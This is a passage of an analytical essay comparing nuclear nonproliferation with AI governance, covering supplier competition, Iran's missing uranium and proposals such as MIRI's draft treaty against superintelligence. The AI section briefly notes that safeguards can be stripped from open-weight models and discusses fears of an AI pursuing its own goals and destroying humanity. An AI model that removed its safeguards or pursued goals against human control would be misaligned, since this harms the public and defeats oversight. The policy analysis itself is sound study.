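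The established suppliers can also undercut one another. Eliza Gheorghe, a political scientist, argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that nuclear weapons spread when suppliers compete for customers, because a buyer can then play them off against each other to get better equipment, lower prices and, above all, looser conditions on the equipment's use. She calculates that a buyer who can set any four of ten suppliers against each other has 210 combinations to choose from, compared with five if there are only five suppliers. These figures count the buyer's options but do not measure how much better the deals become.

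The great powers, which Gheorghe calls *thwarters*, try to restrict this trade. She expects them to be most successful when one great power dominates the world, least successful when there are three or more, and less successful when their rivalry is intense. She therefore predicts the most new nuclear states in the early Cold War, fewer in the late Cold War, when relations between the superpowers had improved, and fewer still after it ended. The counts fit her prediction, but they depend on how one dates India's bomb. Gheorghe uses its 1974 test, while Miller writes that India first assembled nuclear weapons by the end of the 1980s.

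| Period | Length | New nuclear states, with India in 1974 | New nuclear states, with India in the 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | 30 years | 7 | 6 |
| 1975–1990 | 16 years | 2 | 3 |
| 1991–2014 | 24 years | 1 | 1 |

By Gheorghe's dating, a new nuclear state appeared about every four years in the first period and every eight in the second. By Miller's, one appeared about every five years in both periods, so the rate did not fall until the Cold War ended. The rate fell after the Cold War by either dating, but the number of great powers was only one of many things that changed after 1990.

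Gheorghe expects more proliferation as American dominance ends, because rival great powers will find it hard to agree on what not to sell. She sets aside the question of why states want nuclear weapons and assumes that security is the main reason. Her theory is about how easily a willing state can get what it needs, so even if it is right, it does not show that resources decide which states are willing.

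### The nuclear states that never appeared

India's 1974 test seemed to confirm an old fear that nuclear weapons would become common. In October 1960, presidential candidate Kennedy said that ten, fifteen or twenty nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, but only five had the bomb by then. His 1963 warning of 15 to 25 nuclear states was also far too high, since Gheorghe counts seven by the end of 1974. McNamara's study listed eight potential nuclear states, of which only China and Israel built a weapon within the ten years it covered.

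New forecasts followed Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The historian Timothy Snyder predicted "global nuclear proliferation" unless Russia was defeated. Miller quotes him and replies that a new nuclear power has appeared only about once every seven years and that the NPT has never come close to collapse.

The political scientist John Mueller thinks the early forecasts were so wrong because few states ever wanted the bomb. In a paper for the Cato Institute, he writes that no "technological imperative" makes countries build nuclear weapons once they can, and that the weapons have not proved to be crucial status symbols. He treats Canada, which could have built them early but chose not to, as typical. Hymans also thinks demand was low, because in his view few leaders are oppositional nationalists.

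Miller and others give the United States much of the credit for the small number of nuclear states, because it protected its allies and threatened to punish those that started programmes. On this view, the forecasters were right about the pressures to build nuclear weapons but did not foresee the policies that would contain them. Their warnings may even have helped bring about those policies, in which case that small number does not show that their fears were foolish.

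Both explanations predict few nuclear states, but they differ about what should happen when allies lose confidence in American protection. If demand is low everywhere, allies should do very little, but South Korea started a weapons programme in the early 1970s and Taiwan sped one up. Japan, in the same situation, only reconsidered its options. Low demand probably explains why most states have never tried to build nuclear weapons, while American policy mattered for a handful that were willing. Mueller himself concedes that the hostility of the nuclear powers accounts for some of the restraint.

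### Pressure and promises

Miller compares six American allies and partners that wanted nuclear weapons. The United States stopped West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan by combining promises of protection with threats to reduce it. West Germany, for example, learned that it could not have both the alliance and its own bomb, and it got a place in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, where members discussed nuclear strategy. The other three, France, Britain and Pakistan, built the bomb. The United States offered France only inducements, made little effort to stop Britain, and waived sanctions on Pakistan in the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

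The comparison suggests that a guarantee works best when an ally could really lose it. But the three allies that stopped also depended most on American soldiers, so the same threats might have failed elsewhere. Miller thinks France mainly wanted great-power status, which an American threat to leave could hardly have provided.

He worries most about intense rivalry between great powers, because they may then put other goals ahead of nonproliferation. Eight states other than the superpowers have acquired nuclear weapons, and by his count five of them (Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan) did so when this rivalry was at its height.

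### Is American influence fading?

*The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) argues that three things made American nonproliferation policy effective and that all three are weakening.

The first is power, which lets the United States reward and punish other states and keep them from turning to another country. On one index of the resources needed to fight a conventional war, the American share of the world total fell from 15 per cent in 1989 to 13 per cent in 2016, while China's rose from 11 per cent to 23 per cent. Chinese and Russian suppliers built 19 of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, and American suppliers built four. In 2014 Vietnam refused to give the United States a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia would sell it reactors on easier terms.

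Agreement between the two American parties also mattered, because a state will give up a programme only if it expects the next president to keep the bargain. The Senate approved an arms control treaty with 93 votes in 1992, but another in 2010 got only 71, six more than it needed. Anderson and colleagues also think other countries are less willing to accept American leadership as legitimate. In a 2020 survey of several democracies, people had a lower opinion of President Trump than of Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping.

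The figures on American power fit the history of proliferation badly. By the same index, the American share was over 20 per cent in the 1960s, when France, China and Israel built the bomb, and much lower after 1990, when proliferation was slowest. Having no strong rival seems to have mattered more than the size of the American share, so China's rise is the more worrying part of the argument.

Anderson and colleagues do not expect a wave of proliferation, since American policy is only one of its causes, but they do expect the United States to have to offer more for the same result. They cite the Washington Declaration of April 2023, in which the United States promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visible deployments, while South Korea only repeated a promise it had already made under the NPT.

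Miller's assessment, published in April 2024, is somewhat more hopeful. He doubts that the war in Ukraine will cause many states to seek the bomb, because Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had no such visible effect. That is fairly weak evidence, since governments hide new programmes and outsiders may not learn of them for years. He agrees that sanctions and American promises are losing their force, but thinks this mainly weakens American influence over adversaries. The United States can still threaten to stop protecting an ally, but it gives Iran little that it could threaten to withdraw.

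He qualified this forecast by warning that if Trump returned to office, weakened the alliances and cared less about nonproliferation, the consequences could be grave in Europe as well as in Asia and the Middle East. Trump returned to office in January 2025.

### Iran after the strikes

Governments have tried nearly every tool in this debate on Iran. Sanctions helped bring it to negotiations in 2013. In 2014 Jenkins asked why the United States and Europe should insist that Iran sharply cut its 19,000 centrifuges if such limits were only a hurdle. He thought convincing evidence that Iran had no motive to build a bomb might be worth more. The 2015 agreement combined denial and persuasion by limiting enrichment to 3.67 per cent in return for sanctions relief.

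President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although Iran was complying, and restored the sanctions. Iran then expanded its nuclear programme. When President Biden tried to revive the agreement, Iran wanted guarantees that a later president would not withdraw again, which Biden could not give. Anderson and colleagues cite a poll in which 72 per cent of Iranians agreed that the experience showed concessions were not worthwhile. Under the decision rule, a promise to lift a penalty has no effect if the state expects to suffer the penalty anyway.

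In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and they attacked again in the war that began in February 2026. Miller had suggested that Iran might try to build a bomb, believing that neither country had the will or capacity to go to war over it. Anderson and colleagues had also argued that American military threats against Iran were becoming less credible. The strikes count against both judgements, at least on willingness to attack.

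The attacks damaged the plants, but nobody outside Iran knows what happened to the uranium. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that on 13 November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026), the agency estimates that this would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The uranium is already enriched to 60 per cent, which takes nearly all the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons. A small hidden plant of the kind Kemp describes could finish the enrichment.

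Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no sign since June 2025 of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites. This is reassuring about those sites but provides little information about any others. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that he said in mid-November that the agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful.

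Iran denies that it wants a bomb and says it is meeting its obligations. Its deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war was permanently over and Iran's conditions were met. He suspected that the IAEA wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. The Business Times notes that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months. Inspections are supposed to reassure a state's enemies, but a state has a reason to refuse them if it expects them to help its enemies choose targets.

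Iran's resources and incentives have both changed. It has fewer working plants, so a bomb would be harder to make, though it may still have the most valuable material. A deterrent probably looks more useful to a government that has suffered two attacks and lost its Supreme Leader in one of them. Iran also has less to gain from restraint, since Trump suggested on 12 November that there was no need for a deal. But its leaders now have good reason to expect an attack if anyone discovers a weapons programme. There is no public proof that they have decided to build a bomb, and it is unclear whether they are more likely or less likely to do so than before the strikes.

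### The treaty under strain

The IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 for failing to comply with its nuclear obligations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes this as Iran's first such referral in twenty years. A referral does not itself impose a penalty, and Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Miller had already warned that great-power rivalry could deadlock the Council.

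The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has so far held up better than many people expected. Jenkins wrote in 2014 that only nine states were known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work while members, and that all but Iraq and Syria had given it up voluntarily or under persuasion. North Korea should also be listed as an exception, because it secretly extracted plutonium while a member and went on to build the bomb.

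Members have long complained that the five recognised nuclear powers do not disarm. The last two review conferences before Miller wrote ended without an agreed document. He finds little evidence that this frustration leads states to seek weapons, and points out that governments that dislike nuclear weapons enough to demand disarmament are unlikely to build their own. An Iranian withdrawal would be more dangerous, since Iran's neighbours would have to decide how to respond.

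### South Korea, Poland and Saudi Arabia

Polls in South Korea consistently show support for acquiring nuclear weapons, and in early 2023 its president spoke publicly about a possible nuclear programme. The country has had the money and skill to build them for decades. North Korea's growing arsenal and doubts about American protection have made the weapons more attractive. Miller nevertheless expected South Korea to abstain for the next ten years. A programme would expose its nuclear power industry to trade sanctions, would probably bring Chinese sanctions, and could end its alliance with the United States.

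South Korea's opportunity to build a bomb may now grow too. The United States made the country give up a reprocessing plant in the 1970s, but in a joint fact sheet of November 2025 it said it supported a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing there. Enrichment and reprocessing plants may satisfy a government that only wants the option of a bomb, but they would also shorten the time it needed to build one if it later lost faith in its ally.

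Poland's situation has changed almost entirely because its incentives have. In March 2025 its prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should pursue the most modern options, including ones related to nuclear weapons. Poland has no enrichment plant or working nuclear power station, and had neither when there was much less interest in nuclear weapons. Russia's war in Ukraine and doubts about the United States explain the change better than any new ability. Miller thinks an American withdrawal from NATO would probably lead to stronger French or British guarantees rather than new national programmes. President Macron had offered to discuss extending French nuclear protection two days before Tusk spoke. A government that accepts such an offer is seeking security without trying to build its own weapons.

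Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2023 that the country would seek nuclear weapons if Iran got them. Saudi Arabia also wants nuclear energy, and several countries are competing to be its supplier, so it can ask for looser conditions, as Gheorghe's theory would predict. Miller feared that the great powers would be reluctant to punish a Saudi programme because doing so might drive the country towards a rival.

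The damage to Iran's plants has probably made a Saudi bomb less urgent, but the missing uranium means that Saudi Arabia could still want one. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Pakistan that treats an attack on one as an attack on both. The published terms do not promise nuclear protection, but if Saudi leaders believe that Pakistan's arsenal would help deter Iran, the agreement reduces their need for their own bomb. Civil reactors would increase Saudi resources only slowly, and would not by themselves provide fissile material ready for a weapon. Saudi incentives could change much faster if Iran tested a bomb.

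## Nonproliferation arguments about artificial intelligence

Few governments have wanted a nuclear weapon enough to start a programme. Far more actors want capable artificial intelligence (AI), mostly for ordinary reasons such as profit, better medicine or military advantage. In the model of access and willingness, willingness (w) is close to one for useful AI and close to zero for a catastrophic attack with it.

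Restricting AI would affect a great many would-be users. According to the first claim, suppression matters most in such cases, but the number of would-be users would also make restriction expensive and hard to keep up. The second claim may be false for the most advanced systems. If nearly every company or government able to build one wants to, motives vary too little to explain who tries, and differences in resources explain most of it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power that AI models require.

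Advocates of AI nonproliferation have two aims that are easy to confuse. Some want to prevent terrorists and other malicious people from using AI in dangerous ways. Others want to stop well-funded developers, who mean no harm, from building systems that nobody can control.

### Keeping dangerous uses from a few people

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for restricting access in a 2025 strategy paper. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls their version of the argument unusually clear and explains the reasoning. AI is getting better at programming and science, so it may one day help people attack power grids or create new pathogens. Some people would try, and one success could kill thousands or millions, which is the situation Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability.

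Hendrycks and his co-authors propose three ways to deny attackers the use of AI. Governments would track advanced chips to limit their spread. Developers would protect their models' *weights* (the numbers that determine what a model does) from theft, and would add safeguards that make a model less likely to help with an attack. For rivalry between states, they separately propose deterrence through the threat of sabotage.

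Toner accepts the danger but thinks denying access to the technology will fail in the long term, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability drops quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil naturally contains a little uranium.

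The burden of withdrawing an AI model would fall mostly on harmless people. If 100 million people used the model and one in a million of them wanted to kill on a huge scale, withdrawing it would deny it to 100 dangerous people and 99,999,900 others.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add several objections in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and malicious people can ignore a licensing rule. Restriction would also leave the market to a few companies. If thousands of products then relied on the same model, one flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

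Safeguards inside a model have a different weakness, because the model often lacks the information to determine what a request is for. A persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud, and only the sender knows which. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and screening orders for synthetic DNA. DNA screening is still a supply-side measure, but it restricts materials that few people need instead of a tool that millions use.

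### How much time denial buys

The most direct way around these restrictions is to use an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can copy it, run it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once powerful models run on local machines, nobody can reliably detect their misuse, so governance modelled on nuclear safeguards is no longer enough.

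In their 2026 follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They offer no measurement, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. That estimate is based on general tests of ability, so the gap could be wider or narrower for the skills an attacker needs.

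Even a few months between a capability's first appearance and its general availability can be useful. Toner calls this period an *adaptation buffer*, in which governments and companies can prepare for attacks they know are coming by repairing vulnerable software, stockpiling protective equipment or improving disease monitoring. She supports modest restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping a new model private for a time. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) gives the example of the company Anthropic, which withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because the model could carry out cyberattacks.

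Suppose that power companies need 18 months to protect themselves against a new kind of attack, and that successful attacks average one a year while they are exposed. With a three-month buffer before attacks can begin, the companies are exposed for 15 months, and the chance of at least one successful attack is 71 per cent. An extra year of delay cuts the exposure to three months and the chance to 22 per cent. But if the companies don't use the extra year to protect themselves, it only postpones the attacks.

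Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them, needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the American government's record on such work has been underwhelming. They still prefer it to denying access, which they expect to become steadily more intrusive. A government that wanted to keep a capability out of reach would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to private ones, and perhaps the publication of research.

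They also point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and have been freely available, yet they became mainly a tool for defenders. But they acknowledge that during the transition, when the internet was young, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. A comparable period with engineered diseases could be far worse, because protecting a population takes longer than patching a web browser.

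### A trial with novices

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since the information is already online. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested part of this argument in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or both the internet and leading language models.

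On the main measure, 5.2 per cent of people in the group with AI completed the core series, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without it. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The result fits the view that practical skill is hard to pass on in words.

But the percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few finishers, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from about 0.7 to 2.6. The data are therefore consistent with AI hindering people, making no difference or helping substantially.

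The trial is nevertheless a useful check on tests in which a model only answers questions. Toner quotes OpenAI's statement that its biology evaluations showed models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. The trial found no clear sign of such help in practice, but it used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for later models. It also measured only the effect on skill, not whether anyone would try or could get the materials.

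On this evidence, denying everyone the best models is a poor way to stop a few malicious people. It is unclear how much these models help novices, withholding them delays malicious users only briefly, and nearly everyone affected is harmless. A temporary restriction on one specific ability is easier to defend, if someone uses the time to prepare.

### Computing hardware and fissile material

The case for denying access to technology is stronger when the aim is to stop someone from training the next, most powerful system. Training requires large numbers of specialised chips, which advocates of restriction compare to the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear bomb. Both are essential physical inputs that are scarce and hard to make.

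The supply of AI chips is in some ways easier to control than the supply of centrifuges. *Summary* (2026), which describes a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. No government that wants centrifuges depends so heavily on three companies. However, most states once could not build centrifuges either, and China is trying to reproduce every stage of chip production.

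The Bulletin objects to comparing AI with nuclear programmes on the grounds that nuclear programmes have a sharp line between civil and military work and AI has none. The nuclear line is less sharp than that, since one enrichment plant can serve both purposes, but an inspector can measure whether uranium is enriched to 4 per cent or 90 per cent. The same chips can train a customer-service program or a system for finding military targets, and an inspector cannot tell which from the chips alone.

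Chips also differ from fissile material in that a trained model can spread as a file, while every additional bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains a new system much better than who uses an existing one. Toner similarly thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of actors who can assemble hundreds of thousands.

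### A treaty against superintelligence

Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, called for hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI, verified by security features in the hardware. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal of this kind. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe. They fear that such a system would pursue its own goals and that humanity would not survive.

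The draft would ban new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 10^25 operations to train, ten times the proposed limit. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

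The text borrows from the NPT but makes no exception for the leading powers, so the ban also applies to the United States and China. Those two countries would run the agreement at first, and each could veto its decisions. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, instead of the NPT's three, and would have to help ensure that it did not leave with the means to build superintelligence.

Limits on chips alone would soon fail. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. To keep the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so in about four years the rule would have to cover single home computers.

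The draft therefore also bans some research, including work on more efficient training and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this but consider it unavoidable. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that without an agreement, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to freedom.

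#### States that refuse to join

One country outside the agreement could defeat its purpose. In a separate article, MIRI proposes rewards for joining, such as access to the members' supervised computing clusters, and penalties for staying out, such as trade restrictions and a ban on chip sales. The last resort is a cyberattack or military strike on the project.

MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea is a discouraging example because it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The world has lived with that, but MIRI believes a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so the agreement it proposes would have to work far better than nuclear nonproliferation has. Iran may have learned from the attacks on it that it needs a deterrent.

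A more hopeful difference from nuclear material is that chips wear out and become obsolete. A state cut off from new chips would slowly fall behind, whereas highly enriched uranium remains usable for a very long time.

### Developers with ordinary motives

A company that builds advanced AI for profit may still fear it. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who runs an AI company and has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, has indicated that he takes part because others would build it anyway. In an invented example of this reasoning, two companies each value being first at 100 and have equal chances of being first if both build. Each believes that, whoever builds the AI, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, which it would count as a loss of 600. The table gives one company's expected gain.

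| | The rival stops | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The company stops | 0 | −60 |
| The company builds | +40 | −10 |

The company and its rival each do better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. An expected penalty above 50 would make each stop regardless of what the other does. If each were certain that the other had stopped, an expected penalty above 40 would be enough. Verification can therefore reduce the penalty an agreement needs, because it removes part of the motive for building.

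The result depends heavily on the assumed 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the companies put it at 1 per cent, each expects to gain 44 when both build, and neither has a reason to want an agreement. Scher and colleagues cite several experts whose estimates are around 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such estimates are personal judgements, not based on any record of similar events, and often differ by orders of magnitude. They consider it speculative that AI with its own goals would cause a catastrophe, and would not restrict people's freedom on that basis.

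Toner leaves this question open. She limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that society could adapt to machines more capable than people. Scher and colleagues also doubt that defences could keep up, since some attacks may be cheap and extremely hard to stop. Someone could reject permanent controls on what the public may use and still consistently support a limit on the largest training runs.

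A limit on training is probably easier to enforce than a ban on misuse because it applies to a few large, visible projects, but it is much harder to agree on. Two governments that compete over AI can both want to keep it from terrorists, and Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* presents essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their countries could coordinate to do so. A limit on training would require both governments to restrict their own companies and give up something they want. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a limit does not exist.

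AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. The comparison still appeals to many governments. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* reports that in September 2026 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union called on the United Nations to consider a body, similar in concept to the IAEA, that could set standards for advanced AI and verify compliance.

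The United States and China did not sign. They agreed instead to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but they have not said what would count as an incident. MIRI's staged plan includes such a channel well before either country accepts any limit on training.
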